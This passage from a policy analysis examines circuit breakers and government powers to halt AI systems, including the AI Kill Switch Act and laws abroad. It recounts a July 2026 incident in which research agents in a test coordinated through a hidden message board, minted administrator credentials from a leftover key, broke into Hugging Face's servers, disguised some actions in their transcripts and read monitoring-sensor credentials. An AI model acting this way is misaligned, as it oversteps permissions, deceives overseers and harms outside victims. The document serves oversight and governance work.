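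Revoking credentials removes particular powers and lets the agent continue its other tasks. Revocation takes effect immediately only if each service checks with the issuer that a credential is still valid. Otherwise the credential works until it expires. On 9 July, the agents obtained access tokens that lasted a year. Agents can also get around revocation by issuing themselves new credentials. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to create new administrator credentials. Cancelling those credentials one by one would have achieved little until OpenAI replaced the key.

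Emptying or freezing a task queue prevents new work, but agents that have already started will finish. OpenAI had to both end the active ExploitGym runs and block the test from launching again. If it had only ended the active runs, the queue could have started replacements, much as clients' retries keep an overloaded server busy.

Cutting the links between agents comes closest to what Gruetzemacher means by breaking the coupling. It also preserves the most useful work, because every agent can continue with its own task. But the links are hard to find. Rebuilding the package service in early July erased the message board, but the agents had a new one within days, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also used several smaller boards. On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 repositories (storage areas in the package service) that had carried messages.

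Removing the agent that coordinates a group may not be enough to stop the group. In the July incident, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, but in a random sample of 30 agents, only 9 had ever received a task that could be traced back to it. Removing that agent would probably have slowed the group without breaking it up.

Blocking outgoing connections protects outsiders but not the company. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily blocked all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes. The same block a day earlier might have done little to stop the agents from taking over the cluster, because much of that attack took place inside OpenAI's network. Shutting down the cluster would have stopped the attack, along with any unrelated work on the same machines. A shutdown can also take a long time to reverse. OpenAI wiped the compromised machines and began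 a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage.

Halting a training run stops it from further reinforcing a model's bad behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which made the behaviour more likely. A breaker could have tripped on the rising rate. OpenAI now plans thresholds for its training runs, with responses that range from immediate containment to corrections before the next run. But halting training does not change a model already in use, so on 25 July the company stopped both training and inference for the research model and models derived from it.

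A business that rents a model from a laboratory has fewer places to put breakers than the laboratory does. The business can stop its own agents, revoke their credentials, empty the queue and close its network, but only the laboratory can switch off the model for all customers or halt its training. The laboratory can't control servers that belong to its customers or to an agent's victims. If the business instead runs a model with public weights on its own machines, the model's developer can't stop inference.

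Responders may also need AI models while they deal with an incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. It then ran a model with public weights on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. A breaker that shuts off all of a company's models could also leave responders without a model they can use, so they need a separate one ready beforehand.

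### Why a breaker has to sit outside the model

Some of the agents held back. One called the break-in at Hugging Face clearly unethical and declined to take part. Another recognised that it should not harm outside systems and paused, but it continued after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces these exchanges, along with one agent's complaint that others ignored its requests to pause. A model's own restraint helps because it lowers the chance that a message triggers another action, which reduces R. But other agents can persuade a model to go ahead, so restraint can't replace a breaker.

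A developer could instruct each agent to stop after sending 100 messages, but the agent might miscount, forget, or decide that its task justifies a few more. A gateway outside the agent can enforce the limit regardless of what the agent decides, by counting the messages and blocking any after the 100th.

The breaker's measurements also have to come from records that agents can't alter. Many agents in the July incident tried to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would check how they had found each answer. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be correct if the agents altered one record of their actions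 while another remained intact. A breaker that read the altered record would then have missed what they were doing.

The monitoring equipment needs protection too. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. An agent with such credentials might be able to silence a sensor or feed it false readings. OpenAI concludes that prevention, detection and response should each rely on several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. For a breaker, this means separate credentials and machines, neither of which can be reached from the systems the agents use.

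Breakers also have to cover a company's internal work, which can be less protected than its products. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests where the agents organised their attack. Those tests also lacked its product safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, it found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

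### Limits that reduce coupling in advance

Breakers are needed less when agents have few ways to affect one another. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose that companies limit a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what the company uses the system for and the environment where it runs. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let the system affect the world, such as a browser or a robot arm, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. Researchers can't yet measure a model's capabilities and tendencies well enough to base rules on them, but a company can change these three conditions today.

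A company would first assess whether the deployment context is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, military work and AI research are. It would then test how a failure could spread to connected systems. It would check whether the task requires each affordance and list everything else that affordance makes possible. It would grant only the permissions the task needs. Stix and colleagues add that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions, so a user's consent is not always enough protection.

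The package service shows why restricting permissions is not enough. After the outage in early July, OpenAI revoked the agents' shared credential and restricted the requests they could make. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could still leave messages using only the access they needed to install a package. This was possible because many agents could both change and see the service's contents. If each agent had used a separate copy, or one it could only read, a message would have reached no other agent. Either design would have cut the contacts through that service, which count toward the reproduction number, to zero before anything went wrong.

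Limits like these are a daily burden, whereas a breaker causes little trouble until it trips. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation, and separate copies of a service take more storage and upkeep. OpenAI had set up the package service as a compromise that let agents install software without contacting the public internet directly. Stix and colleagues also expect commercial and strategic pressure to push companies to give AI systems more ways to act and to use them in riskier settings. A company that relaxes its limits for these reasons will depend more on its breakers.

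### Which cut could have acted earlier?

The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, was the best opportunity to intervene. OpenAI's responders had already established that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Stopping the test would have inconvenienced a few researchers but no customers.

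However, a stop on that day might not have lasted. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July, when it took the package service offline, and it fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents got back onto the internet through another weakness. OpenAI had in effect reset a breaker without removing the agents' reason to look for weaknesses.

The tasks were part of the cause. The set of 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and Wijk and colleagues explain that some tasks in the set were impossible by mistake. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. Setting the unsolved tasks aside, or capping the effort on each, would probably have prevented much of the activity. It would also have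 made the test less informative, since a task that no earlier model has solved may reveal a new model's strength.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is another reason to remove the agents' motive as well as their opportunities.

An automatic breaker on the package service could have acted within hours. The main message board started on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. The agents were only supposed to fetch packages from the service, so even a hundred messages would have been a clear anomaly. A breaker set to trip at that number would have cut the agents' access about two and a half days before they first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. The need for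 such a breaker is easier to see in hindsight, since its designers would have had to recognise that agents could communicate through a package service. The agents might also have moved to another channel.

OpenAI puts more weight on monitoring the models' written reasoning. It claims that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not check this. For its review of past runs, OpenAI had also used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they might do worse on an incident that looks different.

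OpenAI has also changed its rule for acting on such alerts. On 27 June, the test kept running because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Now, if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should come within about an hour of detection.

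That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took days to get from the message board to Hugging Face, and then almost 13 hours to get from one part of its systems to administrator access across several clusters. An hour would be far too slow for the invented loop described earlier, in which activity grew about ninefold every minute. The 30-minute rule is not a circuit breaker, because it depends on people. OpenAI is working on a breaker that ends a test if nobody answers the alert, and it eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would also be a breaker.

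### Pauses by decision

After the incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It used the pause to strengthen and test its research systems, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI describes the cost and the delay to its research as significant.

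The company's leaders chose this pause after an investigation, without a preset limit triggering it. Resuming the largest run required more evidence that the models behaved as intended, and whether that condition was met was a matter of judgement. Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June was also a decision, although the government forced it. The withdrawal had a more specific end, because Anthropic restored access in stages after training a filter to block the known way around the models' safeguards.

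A deliberate pause suits training better than it suits agents that are already running. It can take weeks to find out whether a model has learned to break rules, and a pause gives researchers that time. But once agents are inside another company's servers, they may finish what they are doing before leaders can meet and agree to a pause.

### Missing authority and missing means

OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents on 27 June and the technical means to end a test. Perez's study of reported incidents suggests that organisations often lack either the authority or the means. Nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the cases. Organisations mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop in cases involving agentic systems and physical harms, and the legal or institutional authority in cases involving informational, economic and societal harms.

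If this pattern is right, a company that runs agents should start by building the ability to cut them off. A company whose chatbot spreads false claims may more urgently need to decide who has the power and the duty to withdraw it. Perez proposes a legal obligation to maintain a working way to stop an agentic system at every point where it can be halted. The July incident supports this because each cut left something running.

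The figures are rough. The two language models that coded the incidents could have made the same mistakes, which comparing their answers would not reveal. Deciding whether somebody could have stopped a system is also harder than recording whether anybody did, because it depends on technical and legal details that an incident report may leave out. The bias towards reported harms, mentioned earlier, applies here too.

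The division into authority and technical capacity also leaves out what went wrong on 27 June. OpenAI's staff had both, as well as evidence of what the agents were doing, but they had no limit, agreed beforehand, for when such evidence was enough to stop the test.

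## Can a government halt AI systems in an emergency?

OpenAI could stop its own agents in July 2026 because it was running them. A government runs few of the AI systems it might need to halt, so it has to work through the companies that run them, or through the networks, chips and electricity the systems depend on. Gruetzemacher proposes three national measures against accidental loss of control: authority for regulators to order AI systems shut down across sectors, networks that engineers have prepared to split into separate parts, and emergency controls on who may use computing power.

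### Breakers or orders?

Gruetzemacher lists all three as circuit breakers, although by his definition a measure that waits for an authority's decision is escalatory. A shutdown across sectors always needs such a decision. The other two could work without one only if they were designed to.

| Measure | What has to exist beforehand | What sets it off | Breaker or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown across sectors | Legal authority, and a working off switch at each company | A regulator's decision | Order |
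| Splitting networks | Agreed boundaries and equipment to cut the links | An official's decision or a traffic limit | Either |
| Limits on computing | Control over data centres or over the chips | An official's decision or an authorisation that runs out | Either |

To shut down a sector, a regulator has to learn of the problem, decide that the law allows a halt, and reach every company involved. In the hypothetical loop described earlier, activity grows about ninefold every minute, so the damage would be done before the regulator could act. A shutdown order is more useful in a slower accident, or for keeping systems off after a breaker has tripped.

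Splitting a network resembles islanding in a power grid. Engineers could automate it, for instance by setting the link between two networks to disconnect when traffic from AI agents passes a limit. But agents mostly use the same connections as everyone else, so this would also disconnect people and ordinary machines. Perez cites a proposal by Chan and colleagues (2025) to give agents their own channels, which a provider could shut down while leaving human channels open. A national breaker could then measure agent traffic as well as cut it off.

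An official could ration computing power by ordering cloud companies to switch off certain customers or regions. Perez describes proposals for an automatic version, in which processors stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. This is fail-safe, because the processors stop by default, but it can be slow. If each authorisation lasts a week, a refusal to renew takes effect three and a half days later on average. Shorter periods would halt systems faster, but a fault in the renewal service could then shut down a country's data centres within hours.

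Governments can also require circuit breakers that other people operate. In the US share market, regulators approve the trip points and the exchanges apply them, so no official has to make a decision while prices are falling. This looks like the more promising role for a government in fast accidents, but it depends on finding something suitable to measure for AI agents.

### The June 2026 directive

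In June 2026 the US government caused two commercial AI models to be withdrawn without using any law written for AI. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

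Perez recounts that three days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. According to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards, but it did not publish the directive, state its legal basis or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages after the government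 validated a new filter against the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

Perez uses four questions to assess any power to stop a machine: what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. In June, only the first had a fairly clear answer. Anthropic could cut off access within hours, but not for foreigners alone, so an order about foreign access also cut off American users. The company and the government disagreed about the evidence and about who should have the final say on whether the model was safe. The authority for the order came from export law, which is meant to control what leaves the country.

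The same month, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, though under protest. The government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. Officials can evidently get some halts without the power to order them, at least from large companies with reasons to stay on good terms with them. But a company that complies with an informal request has no order to appeal.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

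On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House, which would create a dedicated power to halt AI systems in an emergency. The bill concerns AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers any company that runs such a system or a product built on one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions annually.

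The bill would not cover a bank that ran a model only for its own trading, because the bank would not be offering the model to anyone. It might also not cover a developer that only published a model's weights for others to download. DHS could close that gap when it updated the definitions, because it would have to consider how companies release weights. The bill would cover cloud companies and chip makers only if they sold access to such a model themselves.

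The bill would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk. The mildest is throttling, which means slowing the model's output, limiting users' access, or reducing the model's computing power. DHS could also require companies to be able to disable one capability, suspend the system, shut it down completely, or move whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

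Under these graduated measures, DHS could create a real circuit breaker by writing a rule that a model must slow down automatically once activity passes a set rate. But the bill only requires DHS to consider such measures. It requires companies to have the means to stop, without setting a limit at which they must use them.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security may determine that a "covered incident" has occurred and issue an emergency order requiring the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, and report to Congress.

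A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, so a company that used the full 48 hours could go a week without a decision. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Perez adds that the order has no time limit and no conditions for resuming operation.

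The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. DHS must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either. A company earning $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the $20 million fine would be ruinous. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, and paying it might be cheaper than switching off the model. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law, which a large company would probably take more seriously than the fine.

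### An order that comes after the incident

The bill defines four kinds of covered incident. In the first, an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

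Most of this describes adversarial loss of control, but the shopping agents do not sabotage or hide anything, and each pursues its owner's goal. Under this bill, the government could probably act against such a loop only after it had caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Activity in the invented loop doubles about every 19 seconds. If damage grew at the same rate, it would rise from $100 million to $200 million before the Secretary could reach the other two officials by phone. The order would also go to a single company, although the agents in a cascade may run on models from several companies.

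The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) raises the question of whether this exclusion covers the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in two days before the bill was introduced.

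The answer depends on what counts as conduct "outside" a test. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test, since the test had launched them and was still running. The government could reply that the test covered only the sandbox and never included Hugging Face's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government, because it requires a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could rely on that phrase instead. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, though a court might not adopt it.

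OpenAI could also claim that the bill does not cover the model that did most of the damage. That was an experimental research model OpenAI had not released, and the bill applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others. But the bill defines the technology only by the cost of its computing power, so once a company qualifies through its products, the bill may cover its unreleased models too.

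Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), a press release, presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face incident and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. But the bill's text fits the June export-law case no better than the July incident. In June, the government was concerned that people could get around the model's safeguards. No system had pursued a goal of its own, and the government had not shown any deaths or damage, so there was probably no covered incident that would have allowed an order.

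Even if the bill had applied in July, it would have triggered action too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. If the 15 days had started with the internal alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Until OpenAI made the link, DHS would not have known which company to order to stop.

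Congress could bring the bill closer to its sponsors' aims by limiting the testing exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment and by allowing an order when serious harm is imminent. Even with both changes, an order would be too slow to stop a cascade, so a circuit breaker would still be necessary.

Congress may not pass the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or he would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress. Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in the House, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party won majorities in both chambers. But its 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes most bills need, and President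 Trump could veto the bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry. He prefers that the industry police itself, and in September he signed a voluntary accord on audits with six technology executives. Perez notes that the accord has no provision for halting an AI system.

### Halting powers in other countries

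Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven: the EU AI Act, a Californian law, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. He counts broadly, including the Californian law because it makes a developer revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. But the share would rise to seven out of 28 if the 13 US state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem, were counted as one.

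Of the seven, only the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a running AI system. The other four provide for suspending a service or restricting its use. None of the 40 covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply, or how several companies should coordinate a stop. Perez's survey includes no British law, so the table adds the UK's general emergency powers. It also adds the US bill.

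| Law | Who may order a halt | What justifies it | What the order reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | The system breaks the rules or presents a risk | The system's sale and use |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | The Commission judges it necessary | The model's availability |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
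| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The responsible state agency | A serious incident | The running system |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers, through temporary regulations | An emergency that has begun or is about to | Whatever the regulations specify |
| US, H.R. 9917 (proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has occurred | One company's model and its users' access |

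Under the EU AI Act, private companies control the mechanism for stopping an AI system, and no public authority can operate it directly. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can stop it. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the provider's instructions. But the deployer has no independent way to find risks that those instructions leave out. A national authority can require a system to be withdrawn or recalled, which may include disabling it, but may give the company up to 15 working days to comply.

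Responsibility can also shift away from the company best able to stop a system. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider under the Act. The company that trained the underlying model and still runs it may then have to provide only information and technical help, which the Act requires for checking compliance rather than for stopping the system.

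The European Commission has a stronger power over general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and agents. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Fines under the US bill would take 75 days to reach that amount. However, the Commission's power concerns whether a model is on the market and does not include an emergency procedure for cutting off agents that are already running.

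A voluntary EU code of practice asks developers to withdraw a model themselves if they find its risks unacceptable. It names loss of control as one of these risks and lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The list covers what a single model might do but does not mention loss of control caused by many well-behaved agents reacting to one another.

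Korea allows a halt earlier than the US bill would. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order a shutdown of a system that has no such function. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no institution to run it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown.

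Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can order a suspension without waiting to see whether the company acts. For systems already running when the law took effect, an agency can also act if it finds that they risk causing serious harm.

British ministers would have to use laws that Parliament wrote for other emergencies. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as by disrupting communications or supplies of money, food or energy. They can do so only if the need is urgent, the regulations are proportionate, and existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations expire after 30 days, or seven days after ministers present them to Parliament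 if it has not approved them. The Communications Act 2003 also lets a minister order the regulator Ofcom to suspend a communications network or service for reasons of public safety or national security.

Under the British powers, ministers could plausibly order a company to switch off a model, and they would not have to wait for harm. But neither Act requires an AI company to have a working way to shut its models down, and the government did not use the 2004 powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gruetzemacher cites a 2026 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on gaps in how the UK government handles loss-of-control risks.

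Nearly all the instruments in Perez's survey depend on evidence from the regulated company. Aircraft and railway regulators also depend on companies' knowledge, but institutions such as independent accident investigators can question it. If a law requires the developer's report before a halt can begin, a victim such as Hugging Face, which noticed the July attack first, has no formal way to start one.

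### Preparation and warning levels

A government also has to decide when to use its powers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Models with public weights were even harder to monitor, because anyone could run and modify them.

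Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They say developers should prepare rapid, flexible containment measures, decide who must be told as an incident grows, and practise these procedures regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and keep track of computing resources. California and New York have already passed laws requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But Perez points out that neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model after receiving the report.

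The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a possible scale for such decisions, based on methods that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. The scale has seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level depends on where these appear and how often.

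| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

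These levels would be useful for deciding how to prepare. At Level 2, for example, a government could require companies to test their off switches, and at Level 3 it could keep a response team on call. The levels would not work as trip points, because analysts have to collect and compare incidents before assigning a level. By the time they agreed on Level 5, corrective measures would already have failed.

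Like the US bill, the scale also has trouble with the July 2026 incident. The incident began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents hid some of their actions and harmed another company, which belongs to Level 4. The scale could miss accidents altogether, because agents caught in a feedback loop may show none of the seven indicators, leaving it at Level 0 during a cascade. A government worried about accidents would need to add measures of how agents interact, such as how strongly the actions of different companies' agents are correlated.

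Preparation matters whatever the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident and found a serious gap in participants' understanding of the consequences. Officials with the same gap would probably spend the first hours of an emergency working out what was happening.

### The case against a government halting power

Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. A voter could support that requirement without wanting a minister to control the shutdown.

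One objection is that officials will make mistakes, because they would be deciding quickly about systems they did not build, largely on evidence from a company with an interest in the outcome. In June 2026, the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the bypass was dangerous. Under the US bill, a company would have to obey a mistaken order while it appealed. Suspending the order during an appeal would defeat the order's purpose in a real emergency, so a short expiry date is the better protection. Perez proposes that each order state its reasons, identify the activity to stop, and lapse unless officials show again that it is necessary. British emergency regulations already expire in this way. Each order should also specify the conditions for resuming the activity and who can certify that the company has met them.

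A government could also use a halting power for political ends, such as punishing a company that had criticised it or helping a competitor. Outsiders could not check the finding behind the June directive because it had not been published. H.R. 9917 would improve on this by requiring a report to Congress and allowing judicial review, although it would not oblige the Secretary to publish the reasons. Rejecting the bill would not remove the risk of misuse, because the government has already shown that it can use export law instead, with fewer safeguards.

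A president could also misuse the power to halt AI systems by refusing to use it. According to AP, Trump regards AI as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market. A president with this view would have a strong reason to delay an order that might lower share prices. An automatic circuit breaker would not depend on the president's decision, as long as officials could not quietly raise the threshold that triggers it.

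The most immediate objection to a government halt is the disruption it would cause. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the bill raises concerns about business continuity, because companies that build on a model would lose it if the government ordered a shutdown. In June, users who were not the target of the directive lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. H.R. 9917 would require DHS, when writing its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require backups. But an order would only have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Congress could easily expand that test to include the harm from the halt. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

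A government order needs the same protection against impostors as a company's manual stop, because a convincing forgery might shut down a model that hospitals or banks depend on. Perez wants companies to authenticate each command and check that the sender has the authority to give it. These checks take time, which matters little for an order that officials have debated for hours but would seriously hinder a breaker meant to act in seconds.

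## Could a halt work across borders?

A national order to halt AI systems reaches only the companies and machines that the issuing government can control. An agent may run in one country, use a model served from a second and buy from agents in a third.

### What one country can stop

In the invented loop from earlier sections, each action reaches 6 agents, and each has a 0.2 chance of responding, so R is 1.2. Suppose 40% of the agents run in one country and agents contact each other regardless of location. If that country halts its agents, an action elsewhere reaches only 3.6 running agents on average. R falls to 0.72, and the loop dies out worldwide.

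A halt in one country can therefore be enough when R is only slightly above 1. If each action had reached 15 agents, R would have been 3, and the same halt would have left it at 1.8, still above 1. A national halt also does little if agents mostly deal with others in their own country, because each country then has its own loop.

A country with large AI companies can halt agents abroad that depend on models those companies run. The US directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. But no such order would stop copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that cloud customers who are cut off can similarly move to providers in less regulated countries, and that a cut-off doesn't affect organisations that own their computers. Moving usually takes too long to matter during a halt of a few minutes.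 However, some companies set up their software to restart automatically in another region when one fails, so their agents could restart abroad soon after a national halt.

Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could effectively manage a major incident involving deeply entrenched systems without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. He says that one of the most significant limitations of his framework is that it does not discuss international coordination.

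### Stopping together, or disconnecting at the border

Gruetzemacher names two global circuit breakers: a mechanism for shutting down AI systems in several countries at once, and a set of protocols, negotiated in advance, for disconnecting infrastructure across borders. He doesn't say how either would work, but experience with markets and power grids suggests what they would need.

| Requirement | Simultaneous shutdown | Disconnection at the border |
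|---|---|---|
| Shared trip point | The same measurement and limit in every country | A limit for each link, which the countries at either end agree |
| Authenticated messages | Essential, because an alarm in one country stops systems in others | Less important, because each country can cut its own end |
| Authority delegated in advance | Operators may stop systems on a foreign signal | Operators may cut links without asking a minister |
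| Verification | Each country can check that the others have stopped | Each country can see that traffic has ceased |

Timing matters because a halt in one place can push activity elsewhere, as the New York Stock Exchange's slowdown may have done in May 2010. AI agents that lost access to a marketplace in one country might likewise move to one abroad.

A shared trip point may be easier to negotiate than it sounds. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities after a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It suggests that even competitors may benefit from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. But governments can't set a shared trip point until they agree on what to measure.

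Delegating authority is politically harder. Activity in the invented loop doubles about every 19 seconds, so ministers from different countries could not confer before the breaker had to act. They would have to let an alarm raised abroad switch off domestic systems without their approval. Each government would also want proof that the others had stopped, because a country that halted alone would bear the losses while its rivals carried on. Inspectors could monitor power use at large data centres, but they would probably miss small sites running open-weight models.

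Disconnection at the border requires less trust. It resembles splitting a power grid into islands and has the same drawback, which is that each island has to supply itself. A hospital that relies on a model hosted abroad would lose access to it, even if both countries' systems were working normally. Disconnection also would not stop a loop already running inside a country, so it is most useful for protecting countries the loop has not yet reached.

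### The tension over the most severe incidents

Gruetzemacher's summary table lists these international measures under Class 2, the most severe incidents, although he considers breakers generally unsuitable there because a false alarm would do so much harm. He also requires extremely high confidence and the highest level of political approval before anyone takes a Class 2 measure, whereas a breaker trips automatically, without waiting for approval.

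Much of this contradiction comes from treating geographical reach as severity. The table assigns measures within one facility to Class 0, national measures to Class 1 and international ones to Class 2. But pausing one kind of shopping agent in fifty countries would do little harm, while a country that shut down its own electricity supply could cause a catastrophe. An automatic international breaker is reasonable for the shopping agents, but the electricity supply calls for an escalatory measure, even within one country.

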